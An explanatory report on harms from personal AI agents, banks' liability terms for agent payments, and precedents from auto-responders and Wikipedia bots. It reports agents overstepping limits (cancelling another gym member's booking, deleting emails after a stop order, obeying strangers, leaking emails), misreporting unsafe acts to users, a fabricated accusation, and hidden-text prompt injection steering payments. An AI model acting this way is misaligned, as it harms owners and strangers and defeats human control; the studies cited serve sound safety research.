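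An agent can also take something from a person it never contacts. An Australian gym member named Andrew used OpenClaw to book his classes and was fourth on a waiting list. He asked only whether the agent could move him to the top. It found that the booking system would let it cancel other people's reservations, tested this on the person in first place, and succeeded (Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*). Andrew asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't. Cyber Daily reported that the other member would have to rejoin at the back of the list.

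In another case, Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. The agent also made him a profile on a dating site for agents and began screening matches. Luo thought the profile misrepresented him, and his potential matches were considering someone who hadn't decided to look for a date. A popular profile on the same site used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no agent and hadn't consented (The Star, *Hot bots*, 2026).

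### A stop command that failed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to help clear her inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails anyway and continued when she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the Mac Mini hosting it.

The agent harmed its owner, Yue, but her case is relevant to strangers because it shows how an owner's control can fail. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue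 said her instruction to ask first was lost during compaction.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. If so, a specialist in AI safety didn't know the right way to stop her own agent. If the agent had been sending emails instead of deleting them, it would have sent more messages that she couldn't take back while she ran to the computer.

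### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, the most detailed study of such agents, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, each on its own rented virtual machine, with email, long-term memory and access to a Discord chat server. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents at the team's invitation, sometimes kindly but often trying to make them misbehave.

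Four agents, called Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One of the study's eleven cases took place after the two weeks.

| What the researchers tested | What happened | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a stranger's secret | Ash wiped its own mail set-up, but the secret stayed in the mailbox | The owner |
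| Orders from people who weren't the owner | Agents obeyed most of them; Ash handed over 124 email records | The owner and people who had written to the agent |
| Private details inside emails | Jarvis refused to give a Social Security number alone, then disclosed the whole email containing it | The owner and correspondents |
| Endless tasks | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days | The owner |
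| Large attachments | The mail server stopped working after ten emails | The owner |
| Politically sensitive questions | The model provider's service cut off Quinn's replies | Whoever asked |
| Pressure after a real mistake | Ash had publicly named six researchers without asking; it deleted memories, agreed to leave the server and ignored other users | The researchers and other users |
| Recognising the owner | Ash detected an impostor in one channel but obeyed the same person in a new one | The owner |
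| Sharing skills | Doug taught Mira to download research papers | Nobody |
| Control by an outsider over time | Ash tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the server | Other owners and users |
| Spreading an accusation | Ash emailed a fabricated accusation to its whole contact list | The person accused and the recipients |

People other than the owner bore at least some of the harm in five of the eleven cases. Most of that harm began when an agent obeyed the wrong person. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently or most recently. A written instruction to obey only the owner doesn't solve this, because the agent often can't reliably check who is speaking. If someone has emailed Ruth about a family illness, their privacy therefore depends on whether her agent can recognise Ruth and how it handles a stranger's request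 to see her mail.

The agents resisted in five other tests. They refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, to forge an email's sender and to alter stored emails. Doug and Mira rejected a claim that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, although they checked it by messaging the account that was supposedly stolen. Doug also warned Mira, without prompting from the researchers, that one person was making the same suspicious requests of both of them.

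The study can't be used to rank the models. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, appears in seven of the eleven case studies, but Doug and Mira also ran commands for strangers, and the researchers chose which agents to approach and didn't record every failed attempt. They said they wanted to show that serious failures could happen, which takes one example of each, and they didn't try to estimate how often such failures would happen.

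People started most of the agents' actions, and even when told to work independently, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run because of software bugs, but the agents showed little more initiative after the researchers fixed the set-up. These results are mildly reassuring about the risk of agents contacting strangers on their own, at least as of February, but less so about agents that anyone can message, because most of the serious failures required only a persistent stranger.

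### Later tests, without an attacker

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a persistent stranger pressing them. They gave the agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching a web page, and simulated an innocent fault, like a missing file or a page error. In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with a fault (64.9%), the agent did something the researchers rated at least moderately unsafe. In half of these cases, it did not tell the user.

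That figure is far too high to use as a rate of harm to strangers, because every run contained a fault and many of the unsafe acts consisted of looking through files or websites unrelated to the task. Cases of agents contacting other people without permission are more relevant. The main set of runs, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, had 192 such cases in 912 runs with faults, though the email tool only simulated sending.

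The same model behaved very differently depending on the software around it. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in four agent frameworks, 228 times in each, with a fault in every run. They counted 10 cases of unrequested contact with Claw Code, 16 with Magentic-One, 55 with OpenAI's Codex and 111 with the HAL Generalist Agent. This elevenfold difference is good evidence that framework developers can do a lot to protect strangers, whichever model an owner picks.

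GPT-5 is older than the Claude model in *Agents of Chaos*, but smaller sets of runs used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and, in a pilot of 80 runs, Claude Opus 4.8. Unsafe behaviour appeared with every combination of model and framework, and setting GPT-5 to reason for longer didn't make it less frequent. In one early trial, an agent running on GPT-5.2 couldn't find a file on a researcher's website and searched the researcher's other public files instead. One contained test questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

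### Crowded channels

Some harm comes from the volume of what agents send, even when each item is harmless alone. Matplotlib's volunteers, for example, faced a surge of code from agents. The pressure may grow, since a projection from February had Claude Code alone writing more than 20% of public changes on GitHub by the end of 2026. But many of those changes are to people's own projects, where no stranger has to review them.

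Job applications could suffer in the same way. In an invented labour market, 1,000 people each apply by hand for 10 of 100 jobs. Each employer gets 100 applications and, at five minutes each, spends about eight hours reading them. If agents let everyone apply for 50 of the same 100 jobs, each employer gets 500 applications and needs nearly 42 hours. Employers will skim or buy screening software, and an applicant who wrote one careful letter will lose the attention it would have received, even though every agent did what its owner wanted.

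Agents can also crowd together because they reason in similar ways. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on two models, and most personal agents probably run on a handful. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a routing experiment in which agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the road with less traffic. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged under an hour per journey, but no agent did. The agents bore much of the harm themselves, and did worse than the people in mixed groups with many agents. The opposite problem is unused capacity, which *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found in groups of nine agents with the same information. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. A small change to the software can therefore spread agents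 out, but someone has to make that change across agents that belong to different people.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when each member of a group has their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in which people needed to share something scarce and ran them with up to five models, all newer than those in *Agents of Chaos*. In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone, while in another, each person had an agent and the agents could message one another. The table shows the average results for two Claude models in three of the four settings.

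| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release: value added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

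The fourth setting is closest to everyday use. Groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of personal agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had already committed before reading it. In most episodes, some agent made a change that went against the request, and the two Claude models invented a claim about a person in more than half of episodes. Opus 5, one of those two models, judged which claims were invented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

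In the computing budget task, larger teams did worse partly because fewer agents did anything. As teams grew from four people to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Paliskara and colleagues were able to fix many of these failures. In the clinic, giving every agent clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's rate. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed group orders, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change.

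The study is good evidence that giving each person a competent agent can lead to a worse result for the group. It doesn't show that agents do worse than people, because no people tried the same tasks. The scenarios were also designed to make the requests conflict, and strangers can rarely share a single agent. However, a booking platform could require every agent, whoever owns it, to read its messages before committing.

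### Why the cases don't give a rate

The rate of harm can't be calculated because nobody publishes a denominator, such as the number of messages agents send to strangers each month. Public incident lists only count incidents. One list has recorded 59 agent incidents since July 2025, which would be a high rate if there were 1,000 active agents and a very low one if there were five million.

The press also picks unusual cases. Yue's post drew close to ten million views largely because she works in AI safety, and Robb reviews gadgets for an audience. A retired teacher whose agent sends a muddled message to a plumber won't make the news. This selection can exaggerate harm, but it can also hide it. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list could hardly have reported the agent, because they didn't know about it.

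Incident logs can introduce errors. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) attributes the fake profile with June Chong's photographs to OpenClaw. But the news report it draws on quotes a professor, Andy Chun, who thought a person had probably linked an agent to an existing fake account that used her photographs. An impostor could have done Chong much the same harm without an agent.

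Staged tests avoid these problems, but researchers design them to provoke failure, and the software changes within months. Overall, the evidence shows that ordinary owners with no bad intentions have triggered most of these kinds of harm. Most of the documented losses are small, and the worst depended on what the agent happened to know or could access.

### A small error rate among many owners

Small losses can still add up. Suppose 100,000 owners each have an agent that sends 20 messages a day, and one message in 1,000 is faulty, meaning it is false, goes to the wrong person or reveals something private. The agents send 2,000,000 messages a day, and 2,000 faulty messages a day is 730,000 a year.

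Each owner would see a fault only once every 50 days, if they noticed it at all, so they could sincerely report that the agent works well. If a tenth of the messages go to people the owner doesn't know, and those messages are as likely to be faulty as the rest, strangers get 200 faulty messages a day.

Whether this is worse than owners writing their own messages depends on how many they would have sent and how often they would have made mistakes. Suppose each owner would have written five messages a day, for a total of 500,000, with a mistake in one of every 500. They would have sent 1,000 faulty messages a day. The agents would then have half the error rate but produce twice as many faulty messages, because they send four times as many messages overall. Supporters of free delegation could correctly cite the lower error rate, and supporters of restriction the higher total. The total matters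 more to recipients, but the error rate may matter more to owners, who also benefit from the 1.5 million extra messages.

Agents that share a model can also make mistakes at the same time, whereas people's mistakes are mostly independent of one another. If an update raised the error rate to one in 100 for a day, the same owners' agents would send 20,000 faulty messages before most of the owners noticed.

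### Data that would settle it

The most useful figure would be how many of every 1,000 messages that agents send to people who haven't dealt with the owner before are faulty. Recipients often can't tell that an agent wrote to them, so the data would have to come from the senders. OpenClaw could ask owners to volunteer their logs, with names removed, and independent reviewers could check a random sample.

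The sample would need to be large. If one message in 1,000 had a fault, a sample of 3,000 would still contain no faults about 5% of the time. Estimating that rate to within 20% would take roughly 96,000 messages. Reviewers would also often need the owner's help, because they couldn't tell from the text alone that, for example, a guesthouse doesn't owe a deposit.

The same reviewers should also check messages that the owners wrote themselves, without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote each one. Otherwise the study could not show whether agents are worse than people. It would also need to record how many messages each owner sent before and after getting an agent, because the total number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls.

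A framework's developers could also test an approval step by switching it on for a random half of new owners and comparing complaints, corrections and faulty messages between the two groups over three months. That would show how much harm the step prevents and how many owners turn it off. Platforms' complaint figures for declared agents and for people would add evidence from recipients.

Owners who volunteer their logs are probably more careful than average, and they would know that someone was checking. A low rate of harm by their agents would therefore prove little about other owners' agents, though a high rate would be hard to dismiss.

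## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money

When an agent sends 4,000 dollars to the wrong place, the loss is an exact sum, unlike the harm a muddled email does to its recipient. The owner, the bank and the agent's supplier each have grounds for saying that one of the others should bear the loss. In the autumn of 2026, several large American banks told their customers that the owner would bear it. If the banks paid instead, they would probably recover part of the money through fees and lower interest, including from customers who have never used an agent.

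### How the banks shut agents out

The banks began restricting agents in mid-October, about five weeks after Meta launched Muse. On 14 October, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase announced on its third-quarter results call that it would also block agents, because thousands of "rogue agents" might appear. Citi said outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there.

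On 22 October, Axios reported that major banks had detected agents operating in customers' accounts. Axios reporter Madison Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many customers had given an agent their username or password, against the bank's terms. Reports called this activity "unauthorized", meaning the bank hadn't approved it, but the customer usually had. Under payment law, the customer's permission is mostly what matters.

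JPMorgan and Bank of America were the first banks to change their terms on AI agents, followed by PNC and Citizens, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Citi changed its online agreement in the week of 16 November, and Wells Fargo's changes were due to take effect on 24 November. *ธนาคารสหรัฐฯประกาศกร้าว ใครใช้ AI Agent ให้ดูแลตัวเองแม้ถูกแฮ็ก* (2026), from the Thai news site posttoday, also lists Capital One among the banks that bar agents or refuse to cover losses the agents cause.

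### What Citi's customers accept

Citi's online user agreement (2026) now has a section on outside AI agents. It cautions customers against using them but does not ban them. A customer who uses one anyway accepts that Citi will treat whatever the agent does as "authorized by You". The same applies if the login details she gave the agent are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", so she would be responsible for what a thief does with details stolen from the agent.

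She also accepts responsibility if the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The sentence about leaked passwords has no such exception.

The agreement defines an agent as software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for a customer. Read literally, the definition covers a budgeting app or a password manager. Agents that Citi provides through its website or app are exempt, even if another company made them.

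The new clause about leaked passwords changes less than the headlines suggested, because another section, which Citi's notice of changes doesn't mention, treats any access with a customer's login details as duly authorised. The new clause mainly makes explicit that this includes login details taken from an agent.

### Rogue agents and idle deposits

The banks' first reason is security. Like shops, they have trouble telling an agent using its owner's password from a thief. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) points out that banks built their fraud controls on the assumption that a human is behind every session. It cites Zelle, the instant payment service, where banks, regulators and customers spent years disputing who was responsible for scams. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and worries about customers who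 can't trace funds an agent has moved.

The second reason is cheap deposits. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, who warned that assistants could move households' idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%, so 10,000 dollars earns 10 dollars a year there instead of at least 330. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about 47 billion dollars a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings.

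Both reasons are probably real, and a bank's later rules may show which matters more. Moving savings to the customer's own account at another bank carries less risk of theft than paying a stranger's invoice, but the first bank loses a deposit. If a bank let approved agents pay invoices but still stopped them from moving savings, it would be hard to believe that the reason was safety.

### California's examination

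Regulators seem to treat barring agents from accounts differently from making customers bear the losses when agents get in. In October, they privately welcomed the access restrictions, according to Albu. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said regulators were reportedly looking harder at the banks' liability policies. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts.

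The state could object to a term even if no court would enforce it, because a customer who reads that a theft counts as her own act may never ask for her money back.

Customers have had little official guidance. Federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance throughout the year, while state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach, as Pape wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

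### When a transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers most electronic payments from personal accounts, including debit card and Zelle payments. It does not cover business accounts or most wire transfers.

A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But if the customer "furnished" someone with the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. In the official commentary's example, a relative or colleague takes more than the customer agreed to, and the customer bears the whole loss. The exception doesn't cover someone who got the card or code from the customer by robbery or fraud.

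If a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it:

| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or code was lost or stolen | 50 dollars |
| Later than that | 500 dollars |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit on later transfers that a prompt report would have stopped |

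If a customer reports late, she can lose up to 500 dollars, but the bank can charge her more than 50 only for transfers that it shows an earlier report would have prevented. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on her card.

The Act also gives the bank the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised, and requires it to investigate errors that customers report. Citi claims in its agreement that it has "no responsibility or other obligation to investigate" whether an agent's actions were valid. It can't rely on that clause to ignore a proper report of an unauthorised transfer, because the Act forbids agreements that waive the customer's rights under it. By the same reasoning, a bank can't make a theft count as an authorised transfer by defining it that way in its terms.

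### Whether software can be the person with access

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes a program. A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it, so when an agent moves the money, the likeliest conclusion is that the customer made the transfer herself, using a tool. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated a shopping assistant in much this way, although it was interpreting a hacking statute. The customer can't have furnished her password to a "person" if she gave it to software, but that doesn't help her if the transfer falls outside the basic definition of an unauthorised one.

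A bank could also point to the company behind a commercial agent. A customer who lets Muse log in with her password has arguably furnished it to Meta, which is an organisation. If the owner builds the agent and runs it on her computer, no outside company needs to receive the password. The owner bears the loss under either reading when her agent makes the mistake, but the difference matters more when a criminal is involved.

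Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, says that under Regulation E, sharing a password shifts liability to the customer. That is right for what the agent itself does, but not for what a thief does after later getting hold of the password.

### One loss of 4,000 dollars, three causes

Suppose Ruth banks with Citi, has given her password to the agent on her home computer, and owes a builder $4,000 for a bathroom. The money leaves her account by ordinary electronic transfer, and she reports the problem the day she discovers it.

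| Cause | Ruth's likely loss under Regulation E | Her loss under Citi's terms | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads her instruction | $4,000 | $4,000 | No ruling on AI agents, but the commentary on people who exceed their authority points this way |
| A malicious email misleads the agent | Probably $4,000, with a serious argument for $50 | $4,000 | No court has decided |
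| A thief steals the password from the agent's files | $50 | $4,000 | The wording favours Ruth, but no court has applied it to a password taken from an agent |

In the first case, Ruth tells the agent to get the payment ready for Friday, when she will inspect the work. The agent pays on Wednesday, and the builder disappears with the bathroom half finished. Citi's terms make little difference here, because Ruth would probably bear the loss even without them. She can try to recover the money from the builder, if she can find him, and perhaps from whoever supplied the agent.

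In the second case, a swindler posing as the builder sends an email with hidden text that tells the agent to pay a new account. Ruth can argue that the swindler initiated the transfer by taking control of her software, as he could have done with a virus. She never gave him access, and she got nothing for the money. Citi can answer that he deceived a program Ruth had authorised to pay people, and never entered the account himself. Banks generally treat a payment as authorised if a swindler tricks the customer into sending it herself.

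The contents of the email could matter. A convincing false invoice might have fooled Ruth too, and the bank's comparison would then be apt. Instructions hidden from human readers look more like a hijacking. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* reports that the security company Zscaler found that four of 26 AI models could be manipulated into making payments in its tests. This is good evidence that the danger is real, though it doesn't show how often people lose money.

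In the third case, a thief copies the password from a file on Ruth's computer, logs in and sends himself 4,000 dollars. If Ruth furnished the password to anyone, it was to her agent, not to the thief. Citi could argue that her sharing it led to the theft, but Regulation E doesn't increase her liability for carelessness. Citi's terms depart furthest from the statute in this case, and the bar on waivers seems most likely to make them unenforceable here. Citi would have a better argument if she had given the password to a company and one of its employees had used it, since the exception might cover the company's staff.

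If Ruth sees her agent misbehaving, she should change the password and tell the bank at once that the agent no longer has her permission. Any transfers it made after the bank was told would count as unauthorised, even if a court treated the agent as a person with access.

The agent's supplier is mostly not involved in this dispute, because Regulation E mainly governs the bank that holds the account. But a company that issues its own card or code to access a customer's account, without an agreement with the customer's bank, can take on many of a bank's duties under the regulation. Storing a password issued by a bank such as Citi probably doesn't count as issuing a card or code. A supplier that created its own payment code for agents might have to refund thefts itself.

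Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect payments made by AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to lawsuits.

### Credit cards

If the agent uses a credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, without the deadlines that apply to bank accounts. Cardholders generally owe nothing if a thief used only the card number, so Ruth would be well protected if someone stole hers from her agent's files.

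The law has no exception for furnished access, but it counts a charge as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than 500 dollars. The associate spent about 5,300, and an Alabama court held the cardholder responsible. Ruth would probably be responsible too if her agent misread its instructions. A Citibank card agreement similarly makes customers pay for transactions by people they let use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible".

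She would still be better off paying by card than by bank transfer. If the builder took her payment and never finished the bathroom, she could dispute the charge and withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigated, whereas a bank transfer would already have left her account.

### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, a customer generally loses at most 50 euros if someone pays with her stolen login details, and the British limit is 35 pounds. But a customer who was grossly negligent with those details can bear the whole loss. A bank could argue that pasting a password into a file for a self-built agent was grossly negligent. An American bank can't use that argument to make a customer bear more than Regulation E allows.

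British customers are better protected when a swindler tricks them into sending money. Since October 2024, according to Callsign, banks have had to reimburse victims of this crime, known as authorised push payment fraud, for up to £85,000. A customer in Leeds who fell for the builder's false invoice could therefore recover money that an American probably couldn't. It is unclear whether she could recover it if the swindler had fooled only her agent.

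European law also allows licensed companies to start payments from a customer's account with her consent, and requires banks to give them access. Few hobbyists would apply for such a licence, but their agents could work through a company that has one.

### Access without the password

The simplest alternative is open banking, in which outside software uses a delegated token from the bank instead of the customer's password. Citi still allows some open-banking companies to read account information, but not to make payments. Truthifi's *Connect Guide* describes a service that links a Citi account to ChatGPT in this way.

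With read-only access, Ruth's agent could notice the builder's bill and draft the payment, which Ruth would then send herself. The agent couldn't lose the $4,000 in any of the three ways, because it couldn't make payments or leak a password. It could still reveal her balance and spending to someone who misled it.

The bank also benefits from seeing which software is connected. In *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026), Akoya warns banks that they may see little of their customers' agents unless they build such connections. Akoya sells these connections, but its warning is sound, because a customer whose bank offers no token will often share her password.

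A separate account limits the damage from an agent that makes payments. The brokerage Robinhood keeps an agent's funds apart from the customer's other money, sets spending limits and offers a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Robinhood still leaves the risk with the customer. If Ruth put 300 dollars in such an account and turned off overdrafts and automatic top-ups, a misreading or a malicious email couldn't cost her 4,000 dollars. The account would also hold too little to pay the builder, so large payments would need her approval.

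A stolen Mastercard Agent Pay token is much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number. Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also leave a record that an agent made the purchase with the cardholder's permission. That record would help the cardholder dispute a payment that went beyond what they allowed, and help the bank refuse to refund one that didn't.

American Banker quotes an expert who wants banks to send all agents through one controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules. This would be safer than shared passwords, provided that self-built agents could use it too. Beliūnas notes that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design an official way in for Meta, so the blocks may be temporary for the largest suppliers, but hobbyists have nobody to negotiate access for them.

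### Who can prevent each loss most cheaply

Misread instructions are easiest to prevent on the owner's side. The bank sees a valid payment of 4,000 dollars to a builder and can't know that Ruth meant it to go out on Friday. A framework developer can write an approval screen once for all users, showing the payee, amount and date, and Ruth needs only a few seconds to read it. If the software never offered her that step, its supplier has a weaker case for leaving the whole loss with her.

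Both the supplier and the bank should guard against the malicious email. The supplier can require the owner's approval before an email can change a payee's account number. The bank can check whether the name matches the new account and hold a first payment for a few hours. Ruth can do little to help, because she may never see the hidden text.

The bank can do the most about stolen passwords. It can offer tokens in place of passwords and require a second confirmation before money goes to a new payee. That confirmation has to reach a device the agent can't control, because a code sent by email is useless if the thief has also taken over the agent that reads Ruth's mail. The supplier should encrypt stored passwords, which OpenClaw 2.0 doesn't do.

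A hypothetical example illustrates what such a confirmation might be worth. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers with agents, and each year thieves take 4,000 dollars from one in 1,000 of them, or 400,000 dollars in all. Each customer pays ten new payees a year, and each confirmation takes 20 seconds. At 30 dollars an hour, the customers' time costs about 167,000 dollars a year. If the confirmations stop 80% of the thefts, they save 320,000 dollars. Confirmation is worthwhile under these assumptions, but if Citi's clause on leaked passwords were enforceable, the savings would go to customers and the bank would have less reason to build the confirmation step.

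Banks can fairly reply that full refunds would make owners careless. Someone who expects to lose at most 50 dollars has little reason to move her passwords out of an unprotected file. But American law already protects customers who are careless in similar ways, such as by writing a PIN on a bank card. The banks' argument would be stronger if a customer shared her password with an agent even though her bank offered a safe way to connect it.

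### The ruling and the figures that would settle it

The most useful ruling would decide whether a customer who gives her password to software has furnished it to a person, and whether she has also furnished it to someone who later misleads the software or steals the password from it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation E, could answer the same questions by adding an AI agent to its examples, alongside relatives and colleagues. California could bring a case over the leaked-password clause sooner than individual customers could, because the state doesn't need to find a customer whose loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

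A ruling would settle who pays under present law, but not whether the law assigns the loss sensibly. That depends on how often the cause is a misreading, a deception or a theft. National fraud totals don't help much. American Banker cites 12.5 billion dollars in losses reported by American consumers, but that figure is for 2024, before most personal agents existed. Banks would need to record, for every disputed payment, whether an agent had access to the account, how it got that access, and which of the three causes applied.

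They could then compare losses per 1,000 customers among people who shared a password, people who used a token and people with no agent. If theft caused most of the losses but was rare among token users, the banks could prevent much of the harm by offering tokens. Terms that make customers cover losses from leaked passwords would then be hard to defend. If misread instructions caused most of the losses, bank refunds would mainly make other customers pay for mistakes that owners and suppliers are better placed to prevent.

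## What earlier auto-responders and bots did

Banks haven't yet published figures like these for personal agents, but for decades people have let software answer their mail, edit web pages and buy tickets. If customs and technical rules were enough to control that software, good defaults and honest labels might be enough for agents too. But if the only things that made a difference were laws and companies that could block bots, the guesthouse keeper in Porto can't rely on Ruth's good intentions or a line in OpenClaw's template.

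### Auto-responders that answered each other

An auto-responder is a program that answers incoming mail automatically, for example with an "out of office" notice. Two auto-responders can get stuck answering each other, which is called a mail loop. If Ruth's responder answers a colleague who is also away, the colleague's responder answers that reply, hers answers again, and the exchange continues until a mailbox fills up or somebody notices.

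Loops grow much faster on a mailing list, where every subscriber gets every message. Suppose five subscribers are away, and each has an auto-responder that answers every message except its own by writing to the whole list. One message from another subscriber brings five replies. The other four responders answer each of those, which makes 20 replies, and the next round brings 80. Round *n* produces 5 × 4ⁿ⁻¹ replies, or 5,120 in the sixth round and more than 1.3 million in the tenth. Programmers call this kind of loop "sorcerer's apprentice mode".

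*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004), a technical standard, sets out several rules that prevent loops. The table applies each rule separately to the same list.

| Rule that all five responders follow | Replies to one message |
|---|---|
| None | 6,825 after six rounds, and still growing |
| Answer the same sender only once in seven days | 25 |
| Never answer a message marked as automatic | 5 |
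| Answer only if the message names the subscriber's own address | 0 |

Under the seven-day rule, the five responders each answer the person once and each other once, which makes 5 + 20 = 25 replies. The rule on marked messages depends on an email header called Auto-Submitted, a line of technical information that most mail programs don't display. A program sets this header to "auto-replied" when answering a message and to "auto-generated" when sending one that isn't a reply.

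Nobody could force people to follow these rules. Stuart (2004), in *RFC3834*, told a network operators' discussion list that its members could now cite the standard in "gentle reminders" to subscribers whose responders answered list mail. Compliance was uneven. A developer who had scanned about 100,000 emails wrote in *How to detect automatically generated emails* (2018) that automatic mail was still not always easy to recognise, 14 years after the standard defined a header for that purpose.

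There is no good count of mail loops before and after 2004, so the standard's effect is hard to measure. But the seven-day limit works even if the program at the other end ignores the standard. It also protects the owner, whose own mailbox would otherwise fill up in a loop. Software makers therefore had good reason to include it even though no one compelled them.

Much of the standard would apply to a personal agent. Moore's definition of a "personal responder" includes a program that reads mail sent to one address, classifies it and chooses a reply accordingly, as an agent does when it answers Ruth's mail. Moore wanted the sender line of such a reply to name the person on whose behalf it was sent and to give an address where someone who got an inappropriate reply could ask for a correction, and both would help the guesthouse keeper.

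The rules against loops work less well for agents. The seven-day limit covers sending "the same response" again, but an agent writes a new one each time. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents kept exchanging messages for at least nine days. Refusing to answer automatic mail would prevent such exchanges, but it would also stop two agents from arranging a dinner, which their owners may well want them to do. A more useful rule would limit how many messages agents can exchange before a person has to step in.

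### Approved bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia relies on bots for repetitive work such as removing vandalism and repairing links. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) reports that bots were usually less than 0.1% of Wikipedia's users but made about 15% of all edits in 2014. A faulty bot could damage thousands of articles before anyone checked one.

On the English Wikipedia, a bot needs prior approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers. The owner describes the task, other editors comment, and the committee usually allows a short trial before deciding. The bot policy requires a separate account, normally with "bot" in its name, and a page that identifies the owner's main account. The owner has to repair any damage the bot causes. Approved accounts carry a flag that lets other editors filter the bots' edits. Bots shouldn't make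 more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task.

The policy also tells owners not to use a bot's account to answer complaints about the bot. That rule would have helped the guesthouse keeper, whose reply to Ruth might reach only her agent.

Tsvetkova and colleagues doubted that the system worked well. They studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for humans. They concluded that even well-meant bots can end up in "continuous disagreement", and suggested that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Although their paper is titled "Even good bots fight", they cautioned that the higher count didn't mean bots fought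 more than people, because bots make far more edits and a smaller share of those edits are reverts.

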